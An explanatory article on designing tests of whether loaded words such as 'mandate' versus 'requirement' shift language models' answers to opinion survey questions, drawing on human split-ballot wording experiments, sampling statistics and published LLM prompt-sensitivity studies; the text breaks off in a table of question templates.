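# Testing whether single words such as "mandate" or "requirement" change a language model's answers to opinion questions

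## Background: survey wording and simulated respondents

Answers to opinion surveys depend partly on how the questions are worded, an effect pollsters have measured in people since at least the 1940s. The same problem now arises with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers and marketers have started giving survey questions to models instead of people. Most rewordings of a question should not change the answers. But some introduce a word with political or emotional associations, and a tester can often guess in advance which way that word will shift the answers.

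The question "Do you support or oppose a mandate for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine?" and the same question with "requirement" in place of "mandate" form a matched pair, meaning two questions that differ only in the key word. Hospital staff would have to get the vaccine under either wording, so a respondent who cares only about the policy should give the same answer to both. But "mandate" suggests government compulsion and was contentious in the arguments over Covid-19 vaccines, so a reasonable guess is that it lowers support. A steering term is a word that, like "mandate" here, is suspected of shifting answers in a direction stated before the test.

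### Wording experiments on people

Asking one person both versions works badly because someone who has just opposed a "mandate" will probably want to sound consistent about a "requirement". Pollsters therefore use a split ballot, in which a random half of the sample hears one wording and the other half hears the other. Because the split is random, the two halves should contain about the same mix of ages, parties and opinions. A gap in their answers that is too large to be chance can therefore be attributed to the wording, and it serves as the human benchmark for that word pair.

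How large is too large for luck? If shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two halves say "support", and the halves contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 500 people in each half of the sample and support near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about 3 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be noise.

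A split ballot can compare two wordings for consistency, but it can't show which one is right. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a factual question has a true answer that a researcher can in principle look up, while an opinion question has none. The experiment therefore has no correct level of support for the flu-vaccine rule against which to grade "mandate" and "requirement".

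The oldest famous pair is forbid/allow. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment that asked some people whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing the speeches and forbidding them are in principle the same policy. But according to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75 percent of those asked the "allow" question would not allow the speeches, while only 54 percent of those asked the "forbid" question would forbid them.

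Rugg attributed the gap to tone, writing that "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). Hippler and Schwarz later found support for a different explanation in four experiments with 1,008 German adults, reported in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*. People who don't care much about an issue tend to say no to both the "forbid" question and the "allow" question. The first "no" counts as tolerance and the second as intolerance, so there is a gap even if nobody reacts to the tone of "forbid".

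This second mechanism shouldn't affect the flu-vaccine pair. Switching between "forbid" and "allow" reverses the meaning of yes and no, but "oppose" means opposition to the rule under both "mandate" and "requirement". If lukewarm respondents lean towards "oppose", they should do so under both wordings, so the lean cancels out in the comparison.

The effect of a loaded word also varies by subject. In 1989 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, compared the "forbid" and "allow" wordings in a question about a speech by an admitted communist. Frankovic reports that 34 percent would forbid the speech and 35 percent would not allow it. But in the same year's survey, 19 percent wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32 percent said the law should not allow them.

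The communist-speech items also show how hard it is to change one word and nothing else. The General Social Survey's *forbdcom* item ends "Should he be forbidden from speaking or not?", while its *allowcom* item ends "Should he be allowed to speak?", without "or not". Kalton and Schuman report that adding token alternatives like this has generally made little difference, so the extra words probably don't explain the missing effect. A cleaner matched pair would still have included them in both versions or neither.

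The contrast between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" is the better model for mandate/requirement, because only the label changes and the answer scale stays the same. The General Social Survey asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* reports that in 1985, 64.7 percent of the group asked about assistance to the poor said the country spent too little on it, compared with 19.3 percent of the group asked about welfare. The groups had 762 and 719 members, so by the formula above the standard error is about 2.3 points and the gap is about 20 times that. Across surveys by several organisations, Smith found an average gap of 39 points.

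The gap persisted in the 2014 General Social Survey, in which half of Americans said the country spent too much on welfare and six in ten said it spent too little on assistance to the poor (AP-NORC, 2020). Pollsters still run versions of the experiment. YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) randomly assigned each of 1,110 American adults to questions about either "welfare" or "assistance" programs.

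It would be a mistake to expect gaps of this size from most word swaps. Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed the wording experiments in the 1984, 1985 and 1986 surveys. These are some of his figures for 1986:

| Wording with less support | Said "too little" | Wording with more support | Said "too little" | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
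| Welfare | 23.1% | Assistance to the poor | 62.8% | 39.7 |
| Assistance to big cities | 17.7% | Solving the problems of the big cities | 48.2% | 30.5 |
| Law enforcement | 52.9% | Halting the rising crime rate | 66.8% | 13.9 |
| Assistance to Blacks | 27.8% | Improving the condition of Blacks | 36.5% | 8.7 |
| Drug rehabilitation | 56.3% | Dealing with drug addiction | 60.7% | 4.4 |

Rasinski also tried new labels for defense and foreign aid, and neither change had a significant effect in all three years.

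Several of these pairs are not synonyms. Police forces do more than halt rising crime, and rehabilitation is only one way of dealing with addiction. Rasinski mainly argues that even small changes in wording can alter what the question is about, so that respondents think of different things and judge those. He contrasts this with an older view in which loaded wording mostly sways people who have little education or no settled opinion. His evidence is mixed, but some of it clearly conflicts with the older view. In 1984, the share who wanted more spending on big cities rose from 17.9 to 51.0 percent among people with some college education when the wording changed from "assistance to" to "solving the problems of". Among people who had not finished high school, it rose less, from 30.0 to 49.3 percent.

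Smith found signs of a shift in meaning for "welfare" as well. Answers to the "welfare" and "poor" questions tracked racial attitudes about equally closely, so the popular theory that "welfare" works as a code for race can't explain the gap between them. In most of the surveys he checked, opponents of welfare spending were more likely than its supporters to think their own taxes were too high, but this did not hold for opponents of spending on the poor. Smith concluded that "welfare" raises worries about cost and waste that "poor" mostly doesn't.

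The same could be true of the flu-vaccine pair. If "mandate" suggests a government order and "requirement" suggests a hospital's rule for its staff, a person could sensibly support one and oppose the other. The two wordings would then describe somewhat different proposals, and it would be unfair to call a gap between the answers a bias, whether the respondent is human or simulated.

### How a simulated respondent works

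A simulated respondent is a language model asked to answer a survey question as a described person would. Argyle and colleagues published an influential early version of the idea in 2023. Much of the early research focused on American elections, partly because large election surveys supplied human answers to check the models against (Peng and Yang, 2025, *Recalibrating the Compass*). Researchers still disagree about how accurate the simulations are.

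In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) simulated shoppers by giving a language model a persona, a description of the person to imitate. One persona was a single, 59-year-old female professor with a high income. They instructed the model to play this shopper and to reply only "Yes" or "No". They then quoted a customer who wanted to buy a certain product and asked whether the shopper would be interested in it too. They repeated the identical request several times, and did the same for other personas.

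For the flu-vaccine question, the persona might be a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and the answer options might be "support" and "oppose". Half of the requests would use "mandate" and half "requirement". The same persona can answer both versions if each request starts a new conversation, because nothing carries over between requests. A pollster would give each respondent only one version.

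The repetition is there because the same request can produce "support" one time and "oppose" the next. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. $T$ is the temperature, which many services let the user set. Suppose that at $T=1$ the chances are 70 percent for "support" and 30 percent for "oppose". At $T=0.5$ they become 84 and 16 percent. At $T=2$ they are 60 and 40 percent, and as $T$ approaches zero the answer is "support" every time.

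At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, which can hide or exaggerate the effect of a word. If "mandate" cut the chance of "support" from 70 to 55 percent, the model would still answer "support" to both wordings, and the tester would see no effect. If the word cut the chance from 51 to 49 percent, every answer would flip, and a tiny effect would look like a complete reversal. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and collected 50 answers to each wording of each question.

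Fifty answers per wording give a fairly rough estimate. Near an even split, the standard error is 7 percentage points for one wording and 10 for the difference between two. Tjuatja and colleagues could tolerate this because they averaged over many question pairs, but a tester with a single pair would need far more answers. With 1,000 answers per wording, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points.

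Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is sampled randomly, and by the time the model reaches the word "support", the probability of that word may be close to 100 percent because the reasoning has already determined the answer. Using only that probability would badly understate how much the answers vary. Repeating the whole request from the start still measures this variation.

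Extra repeats can't replace extra personas, however. In Helm and Priebe's statistical model, each persona has its own probability of answering "yes", and repeated requests only make the estimate of that probability more precise. A thousand answers from the Ohio nurse give a very precise estimate for one imaginary nurse but little information about nurses in general. Helm and Priebe also found that several of their ten models, including the smallest Qwen-3 models and Mistral-3-Large, answered "yes" almost always or almost never. Repeats add little information for these models, and their answers leave little room for an effect of wording to show.

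### A model's own stance and its imitation of other people

The persona is optional. Tjuatja and colleagues left it out and gave their models only the survey question with lettered answers. Without a persona, a model gives what could loosely be called its own stance, the answers it tends to produce when nobody has told it whom to imitate. A wording test works whether or not the model holds opinions in any deeper sense. Tjuatja and colleagues also tried a 2023 version of GPT-4 but had great difficulty getting valid responses, probably because of safeguards that OpenAI had built in.

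A wording test can measure a model's own stance or its imitation of human respondents, and the same result means different things in the two cases. Suppose "mandate" lowers support by 8 points. If the model was answering without a persona, many people would call that a flaw, since a chatbot's assessment of a vaccine rule arguably shouldn't depend on which of two near-synonyms the user typed. If the model was simulating the American public, the drop could be too large, too small or exactly right, depending on how much the word moves real Americans. Tjuatja and colleagues similarly argue that insensitivity to wording suits a tester who wants a "bias-resistant" respondent, but not one who wants the model to respond as people do.

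Imitating human respondents is also a harder standard to meet, because a change in wording can shift one group's answers and barely affect another's. In the 1985 survey, Rasinski found that 67.9 percent of conservatives wanted more spending on "dealing with drug addiction" but only 43.9 percent wanted more on "drug rehabilitation". Among moderates, the figures were 65.5 and 64.0 percent. If a set of personas showed the same shift of about 10 points in every group, it might come close to the national average and still be wrong about both conservatives and moderates.

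### Any rewording, or this word?

Suppose a tester runs the flu-vaccine pair and gets 62 percent support for the "requirement" and 54 percent for the "mandate". The word "mandate" may not explain the 8-point difference, because support might also have moved by 8 points if the tester had kept "requirement" and changed "hospital staff" to "people who work in hospitals". A rewording like that, meant to leave the question and therefore the answers unchanged, is called a robustness variant. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, and the answers of all nine shifted significantly after changes as slight as typos, which people ignore.

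A test has to measure separately whether the answers change with rewording in general and whether this particular word shifts them in a consistent direction across many phrasings. Support for a policy in a model's answers could differ by 10 points from one paraphrase to the next, even if "mandate" does not lower it on average across paraphrases. It is also possible for support to barely change with paraphrasing but drop 3 points whenever the word appears.

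## Find out how people respond to the two words

To judge how well a model simulates the public, a tester first needs to know how much people's answers change between "mandate" and "requirement". A model whose answers change with the wording could be making an error or accurately reproducing how people respond, and its answers alone don't show which. It also helps to settle on the human figure in advance, because a tester who has already seen the model's results can usually find an old poll that makes them look accurate.

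No published experiment appears to have randomly given people either "mandate" or "requirement" in an otherwise identical question, so there seems to be no existing figure for how the choice of word changes their answers. Some polls resemble such a test, but their exact questions show that they are not one.

### What the two words suggest

"Mandate" can mean a government order, usually backed by a penalty, or the authority that an election winner claims to have received from the voters. A template such as "Does the governor have a mandate to vaccinate hospital staff?" would bring in the electoral meaning, and "requirement" couldn't replace "mandate" there.

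The word "requirement" doesn't specify who imposes it, which could be a state, a hospital or an insurer. It can also mean a mere condition, as in the requirements for a job. Someone who hears "requirement" may therefore picture a milder policy than someone who hears "mandate".

The messaging firm Main Street One examined over 2.35 million online messages from around August 2021. Its *The First Rule Of Talking About Vaccine Mandates* reports that supporters and opponents of vaccine mandates used "mandate" and its variants about equally, while supporters accounted for most uses of "require" and opponents for nearly all uses of "passport". The firm advised its readers not to say "mandate". But its counts don't show how a word affects the people who hear it, since supporters may write "required" because they already like the policy.

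The counts are arguably more relevant to language models, which learn from text like this. If "required" mostly appears near approval of vaccine rules, a model may lean towards approval after reading the word. The counts therefore support a guess about the direction of the effect, but not its size.

### Name who requires it and what refusing costs

With the short flu-vaccine question, respondents have to guess who imposes the rule, and their guess can affect their answer. In 2012, University of Delaware researchers asked 906 American adults about the legal duty to buy health insurance, using five wordings that all contained "requirement". Medical Xpress' *Mandate divisions* (2012) reports that half supported "a federal requirement", 54 percent supported "a state requirement", and 62 percent supported "the federal requirement, signed by Obama". If each person heard one version, each group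 had about 180 people and the standard error of a difference between groups was about 5 points. In that case, only the 12-point rise with Obama's name is larger than chance would readily explain, and not by a wide margin.

The COVID States Project, a series of academic surveys during the pandemic, found a much larger gap between actors. It reported that 62 percent of Americans supported "requiring everyone to get a COVID-19 vaccine". On average, only 27.5 percent supported businesses using vaccine passports, according to Axios' *Vaccine mandates more popular than vaccine passports*. Matthew Baum, one of the researchers, attributed the low figure to naming businesses as the responsible party. Some of the gap probably comes from the policies themselves, since showing proof at a shop door differs from a general duty to get vaccinated.

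The passport questions are more useful as evidence about a single label. The researchers asked some versions with the term "vaccine passport" and some without it, and support hardly differed. This is a little surprising, because opponents used the term much more than supporters did.

Asking people directly about the words gives a different impression. When the de Beaumont Foundation asked which of seven terms would make people more likely to get a vaccine, 40 percent chose "verification" and 11 percent chose "passport". These respondents saw the terms side by side, which people in an ordinary poll never do, so stated preferences like these can't replace a split ballot.

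The penalty also affects how people respond. In March 2012, Pew Research Center asked about the health insurance mandate in a question that mentioned both the fine for going without insurance and the financial help for people who couldn't afford it. Approval was 47 percent when the help came last and 34 percent when the fine did. Every respondent heard about both, so the order alone accounted for the 13-point difference.

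A better flu-vaccine question would name the actor and the penalty in both versions, in the same order:

> Do you support or oppose a state law that sets a [mandate / requirement] for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing?

The longer question tells everyone about the government order and the fine, which some people would have inferred from "mandate" alone, so the gap will probably shrink. A tester with enough money can run the short and long questions together. If the gap is 8 points in the short version and 3 in the long one, about 5 points probably came from people imagining different policies, and the other 3 are closer to a reaction to the word itself.

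### The 37 percent and the 71 percent

*Things that make ya go…hmmm…*, by the research consultancy Olson Zaltman, compares a YouGov poll in which 37 percent agreed that schools should be allowed to "mandate" vaccines with a follow-up in which 71 percent agreed that parents should be "required" to have their children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella. It concludes that most people don't believe vaccines should be "mandated" but do believe they should be "required". However, the questions differ in more than this wording, since one is about schools and the other is about parents.

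The original questions don't support this. The 37 percent comes from an Economist/YouGov poll in which YouGov (2022) asked 1,500 adult citizens whether "K-12 schools" (kindergarten through high school) "should be allowed to mandate vaccines for their students". The 71 percent comes from YouGov's *Do you think parents should be required to have their children vaccinated* (2022), a one-day poll of 5,069 adults. On the same day, YouGov also asked about vaccinating eligible children against Covid-19. YouGov (2022) had already asked a different sample the school question two weeks earlier. A week after the 37 percent result, YouGov (2022) asked one sample both kinds of question.

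| Dates in 2022 | Sample | Policy in the question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January–1 February | 1,500 | Schools allowed to mandate vaccines | 42% |
| 12–15 February | 1,500 | Schools allowed to mandate vaccines | 37% |
| 17 February | 5,069 | Parents required: measles, mumps and rubella | 71% |
| 17 February | 5,069 | Parents required: Covid-19 | 48% |
| 19–22 February | 1,500 | Schools allowed to mandate vaccines | 41% |
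| 19–22 February | 1,500 | Parents required: infectious diseases | 58% |
| 19–22 February | 1,500 | Parents required: influenza | 50% |

The "mandate" rows and the "required" rows differ in more than the key word. The school question is about giving an institution a power, while the parent question is about imposing a duty, without naming who imposes it. A person could reasonably want a state law requiring measles shots but not want each school to decide for itself.

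The diseases differ as well. The school question mentions only "vaccines", and in the mid-February poll it came after about 30 questions that were mostly about Covid-19 and masks. The conservative site Hot Air (2022) pointed out that people might have had Covid vaccines in mind. If they did, the fair comparison is with the 48 percent who would require Covid vaccination, and the gap falls from 34 points to 11. YouGov seems to have suspected something similar, because its next poll asked about half the sample the Covid questions first and the other half the general vaccine questions first. The overall figures combine the two orders.

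That next poll gives the best of these comparisons, since the same people answered both questions in the same week. The 17-point gap still doesn't measure the effect of the word, because the questions also differed in actor, duty and disease. The disease alone can make a bigger difference. In the same poll, 70 percent would require measles, mumps and rubella shots, 20 points more than would require flu shots.

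Comparing polls from different organisations doesn't solve the problem, because two 2025 polls that both used "requirement" rather than "mandate" differed by nine points. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Amid multi-state measles outbreak, 79% of Americans support routine childhood vaccine requirements* (2025) reported 79 percent support for requiring vaccination to attend school. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Most Americans Favor MMR Vaccine Requirement for Public School* (2025) reported 70 percent support for a similar requirement in a spring survey that made people choose between the requirement and parental choice.

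### Experiments that come closer

An Economist/YouGov poll on 3–5 October 2021 randomly split 1,500 adult citizens into two halves and told both about "mandates at some workplaces requiring workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19" (YouGov, 2021). One half read that the mandates had led some workers to get vaccinated, and the other read that some workers had lost their jobs for refusing. Respondents then said whether they agreed with the mandates. The two halves gave nearly identical answers, and YouGov concluded that people held firm views on vaccine mandates "no matter how they're described".

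That conclusion is too broad because the experiment varied only the stated consequence, and both versions contained "mandates" and "requiring". The result does suggest that many people had made up their minds about Covid mandates by then, which would make any wording less likely to change their answers. Opinions on flu shots for hospital staff may well be less settled.

Other polls from that autumn are consistent with a small word effect on the Covid issue. Gallup's *Biden's Challenge on Vaccine Mandates* lists several on workplace vaccination, with support between 53 and 60 percent. The lowest figure came from a Quinnipiac question that used "mandate" twice, and the highest from an Axios-Ipsos question about a "federal government rule". But the Quinnipiac question also named President Biden, and a CNN question about "requiring" vaccination found 54 percent support.

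Academic experiments have tended to vary something other than these two words. Viskupič and Wiltse (2023), in *Message framing, partisanship, and popular support for COVID-19 vaccine mandate*, tested whether stressing social or economic benefits changes support for a mandate. The experiment closest in design to a test of wording alone is Ericson and Kessler's (2013) health insurance study, *The Articulation Effect of Government Policy*. They told people, at random, either that the government would "mandate" buying insurance and fine those who didn't $700 a year, or that it would "recommend" buying insurance and charge the uninsured a $700 tax. The cost of refusing was therefore the same. The 1,670 participants, Americans recruited from an online labour market, then rated how likely they would be to buy a policy.

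In the first two waves, the mandate version raised the stated chance of buying insurance by 10.6 percentage points, about as much as cutting the yearly premium from $3,000 to $2,000. The effect disappeared in the later waves, after months of public argument over whether the real insurance mandate was constitutional. A benchmark can evidently go out of date within a year. Ericson and Kessler measured willingness to comply, and people may comply with a mandate they oppose, so the 10.6 points don't measure support.

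Counting only supporters can mislead too. In 2013, CNBC asked half its respondents about "Obamacare" and half about the "Affordable Care Act", two names for the same law. Legally Sociable's *Wording matters* (2013) reports that "Obamacare" drew both more opposition (46 percent versus 37) and more support (29 percent versus 22). The main difference was that fewer people had no opinion when asked about "Obamacare". A tester who recorded only support or only opposition would conclude that Obama's name helped or hurt the law, depending on which they recorded. A human benchmark for "mandate" should therefore include "not sure" answers, and the model should be given that option too.

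### "Amnesty" and a "path to citizenship"

A recent poll on immigration found a much larger gap. In *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026) reports a survey of 1,035 American adults in which 45 percent supported "amnesty" and 76 percent supported a "path to citizenship". Support minus opposition was −2 for "amnesty" and +58 for a "path to citizenship", a difference Morris attributes entirely to question wording.

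The two questions differed in wording, but they also described different policies. The amnesty question offered legal status to "people who entered the country illegally", with no conditions. The other offered a path to citizenship to undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. Someone could consistently support only the second, so the 31-point difference in support is weak evidence about the effect of the word "amnesty". A cleaner test would include the same conditions in both versions. It would also have to offer the same legal status in both, since an amnesty need not lead to citizenship.

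A model given Morris's two questions might reproduce the 31-point difference simply by taking the conditions into account. That would count in its favour, but it would not show that the model reacts to loaded words as people do.

### Running a small split sample

The evidence weakly suggests that people support a "mandate" less than a "requirement". On Covid vaccines in 2021 and 2022, the gap was probably below 10 points and could have been zero. There is no usable estimate for flu vaccines in hospitals, so a tester who needs one has to collect the data.

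The method is a split ballot, with the question preferably placed before any others about vaccines and "support", "oppose" and "not sure" as the answers. The wording should match what the model will see. The tester should also record each respondent's party and the other traits that the personas will include, so that each group has its own benchmark.

Sample size is the main expense. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap $d$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each wording needs roughly

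$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people, where $p$ is the level of support. Near an even split, this gives:

| True gap (points) | People per wording |
|---|---|
| 14 | 200 |
| 10 | 390 |
| 8 | 610 |
| 5 | 1,570 |
| 3 | 4,360 |

A survey of 400 people would miss most gaps of a plausible size between responses to the two words, so finding no gap would be weak evidence that none exists. Weighting a sample to match the population makes gaps even harder to detect because it increases the margin of error. The October 2021 Economist/YouGov poll of 1,500 people had a margin of error of 3.1 points, about the same as an unweighted sample of 1,000.

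An online labour market like the one Ericson and Kessler used is probably the cheapest source of respondents. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within such a sample, but its members may react to "mandate" differently from the wider public. The alternative is to pay for a question on a pollster's regular survey and ask for each wording to be shown to a random half of the respondents. YouGov split the sample this way in one of its Economist polls to test a new question about vaccination status.

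The human result should be stated as a range when it is compared with the model's. Suppose 1,200 people take part, 600 for each wording, and support is 5 points lower under "mandate". The standard error is about 3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 1-point rise to an 11-point drop. An 8-point drop in support among the model's simulated respondents would be compatible with that range, but a 20-point drop would not.

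## Separate steering terms from harmless rewordings

The human benchmark covers a single change, from "requirement" to "mandate". A test on a model also needs harmless rewordings for comparison. The tester should classify every planned change as a steering term or a harmless rewording before running any, because the same shift in the answers can be a fault after one change and a sensible response after another.

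*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of test for language software, such as programs that rate tweets as positive or negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the rating, like replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect the tester can predict. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

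Robustness variants call for invariance tests, while steering terms call for directional ones. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating general sensitivity to prompts as instability and framing effects as a shift in one direction. But predicting which way "mandate" will shift a model's answers doesn't mean they should shift. A model might be better if it gave the same answers to "mandate" and "requirement", even though a program that ignored "You are lame." would be defective.

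### Four questions for each change

1. Should the answer reverse? If the change negates the question, swap "agree" and "disagree" before comparing the results.
2. Does the change alter the policy, who acts, or what the question takes for granted? If so, it creates a new question, and different answers are no sign of a problem.
3. Does one political side favour the new word or the old one, or does either have an emotional tone that the other lacks? If not, the change is a robustness variant.
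4. Can the tester say which way the answers will move, and why? If so, the word is a steering term. If not, it can go into a separate exploratory test.

Applied to the flu-vaccine question, they give this:

| Change | Example | Treat as |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "hopsital staff" | Robustness variant |
| Reordered clause | "Thinking about hospital staff, do you support…" | Usually a robustness variant |
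| Neutral synonym | "annual" for "yearly" | Robustness variant |
| Loaded label | "mandate" for "requirement" | Steering term |
| Added premise | "Given that flu can kill hospital patients…" | New question |
| Different actor | "hospital policy" for "state law" | New question |
| Negation | "The state should not require…" for "The state should require…" | Same question with the answers reversed |

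Reordering is usually harmless, but the order of the fine and the financial help affected answers to Pew's 2012 question. It is therefore safer to keep the $50 fine in the same place in every version.

A tester can check whether a political side favours a word by counting how often each side uses it. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, called a word highly partisan if one party accounted for more than 70 percent of its uses, and ignored words with fewer than 100 uses. They picked the 70 percent threshold by inspection but found no significant difference with other thresholds.

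"Mandate" might not qualify by such a count, since both sides used it about equally in Main Street One's messages. The pair still passes question 3 because only one of the words has to lean towards a side, and "require" leaned towards supporters. The count suggests that some of the gap could come from "requirement" raising support, but a test with only these two words can't separate that effect from "mandate" lowering it.

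An added premise can give a respondent a good reason to change an answer, which a change of label does not. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested premises and loaded terms separately. One of its premises was "Immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers." A respondent who accepts that claim has a reason to want less immigration.

With negation, the tester knows in advance what consistent answers look like. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal worded as "They should" or "They should not" do something. With the coding reversed for the negative version, four small models appeared to endorse the action 24 percent of the time under the positive wording and 77 percent under the negative one. Elkins and Chun point out that ordinary paraphrases don't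 support such a firm conclusion, because a model may legitimately interpret two paraphrases differently.

A person who thinks an action is permissible but not obligatory can consistently disagree with both "They should" and "They should not". Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of the responses and found only one such answer among 198, so this doesn't explain their result. This problem could matter more for opinion polls, where negating a question easily turns it into a question about a different policy. For example, someone may oppose both a state law that requires flu shots and one that bans hospitals from requiring them.

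### Where published studies draw the line

Tjuatja and colleagues sorted changes to survey questions by how they affect people's answers. One group contained changes known to bias human answers, such as swapping "allow" and "forbid" or reversing the answer options. The other contained typos and scrambled letters, which people can ignore. This is a good rule where human evidence exists, but there is none for "mandate" and "requirement", so the pair would belong to neither group.

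The rule also depends on questions that match the human experiments. In one example pair for "allow" and "forbid", the first version asks whether voting is a privilege that "can be limited", and the second asks whether it is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". A respondent who believes in a right to vote should answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, regardless of any effect of the word "forbidden". By the four questions above, this pair counts as a new question.

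Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, kept the division into bias and non-bias changes but classed every rewording of the question itself as non-bias. These rewordings included paraphrasing the whole question and replacing five of its words with synonyms. They checked by hand that the meaning survived. But "mandate" could pass such a check as a synonym of "requirement", and any effect it had would then look like general fragility.

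Another option is to sort prompt changes by the part of the prompt they affect. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) separated changes to the wording, the layout, and the presentation of the answer options, such as their order or labels. They argue against merging these into one score because each points to a different cause. Sorting this way helps explain why answers are unstable, but it puts replacing "yearly" with "annual" in the same category as replacing "requirement" with "mandate", since both swap a word for a near-synonym.

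Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, used a numerical limit instead. They wanted to know whether a model's recommendation, say of a laptop over a tablet for college students, survived small changes to the question. A second model proposed a close synonym for one word, and they kept it only if it was near enough to the original in GloVe. GloVe turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers based on which words appear near it in a large collection of text. If $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors, their cosine distance on a scale from 0 to 200 is

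$$d = 100\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and vectors at right angles have a distance of 100. Vardi and Sedoc accepted synonyms at a distance of up to 35, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.65.

They also separated changes that narrow a question, such as "managers" to "HR managers", from changes that broaden it, such as "managers" to "employees". If either kind changed the recommendation, they took that as information about how far the recommendation extends, not as a fault in the original answer. They showed 18 people 24 pairs of questions, and for 23 pairs most people chose the intended relationship. But these people judged only how broad the questions were, and "mandate" and "requirement" could easily be rated equally broad and still differ in tone.

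The distance has a similar weakness. Webson and colleagues trained word vectors on speeches in Congress and found that, on average, about three quarters of a highly partisan word's ten nearest neighbours were words used mostly by the same party. Closeness therefore reflects both who uses a word and what it refers to. Their vectors came from a different method, but GloVe also learns from words that appear near each other in text, so it probably has the same weakness.

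A distance limit can therefore reject two names for the same policy because opposing parties use them, or accept two words with different meanings because one party uses both. It is still an easy way to discard bad suggestions for neutral synonyms. A person should then read each remaining synonym in its sentence and check who uses it.

Reading each synonym in the sentence matters because a word can have several meanings. In one prompt from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a model has to give five synonyms for a word after seeing only the word and its part of speech. Given the noun "mandate", a model could reasonably answer "authority", which fits a sentence about an election winner's mandate but makes no sense in the flu-vaccine question.

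### When the loaded word also changes the meaning

Question 2 is hard to answer for the words testers most want to study, because few loaded words have an exact neutral synonym. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues worded a question about British military help for Ukraine in two ways, using either "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or "Russia's special military operation". Both phrases refer to the same war, but "unprovoked" implies that Russia is to blame, and respondents who take that seriously have a reason to favour helping Ukraine.

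They originally assumed they could change the terms without changing the meaning, but they acknowledge that this is difficult. In the final paper they narrowed their focus to sensitivity to "politically loaded wording", with the policy in the question unchanged. Their terminology results are therefore evidence that loaded labels change models' answers, but weaker evidence that models react to tone alone.

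Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if they leave people with the same beliefs about everything except the factor under study. Calling a country "a democracy", for example, also makes people think it is more likely to be in Europe. If the description lowers support for attacking the country, the cause might be its form of government or its assumed location.

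"Mandate" could work the same way. Even if both versions specify a state law and a $50 fine, a respondent might imagine that a mandate allows no religious exemptions, or that a nurse who keeps refusing will lose her job. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating details evened out people's beliefs across versions about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work.

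They recommend measuring the background beliefs directly. For the flu-vaccine question, a tester could give the same personas each wording in a new conversation and ask whether the law allows religious exemptions and whether refusing could cost someone their job. If "mandate" changes these answers, some of its effect on support may come from different assumptions about the policy. If it doesn't, that explanation becomes less likely, though the tester may have asked about the wrong beliefs.

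How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A market researcher who wants to know whether simulated support depends on the choice between the two words can count the whole difference, whatever its cause. Someone who wants to claim that the model is biased by tone has to rule out a difference in meaning first. I would expect most testers to be in the first position, and they can simply report that the word changed the answers. <br>

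### Put both words in every template

A template is one phrasing of the question with a gap where the key word goes. In a crossed design, every template appears once with each key word. Ribeiro and colleagues generated test sentences in a similar way, filling the gaps in a template with every combination from lists of words. Here are four templates for the flu-vaccine question:

| | With "mandate" | With "requirement" |
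|---|---|---|
| A | Do you support or oppose a state law that sets a mandate for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing? | Do you support or oppose a state law that sets a requirement for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing? |
| B | Suppose a state law sets a mandate for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing. Do you support or oppose this law? | Suppose a state law sets a requirement for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing. Do you support or oppose this law? |
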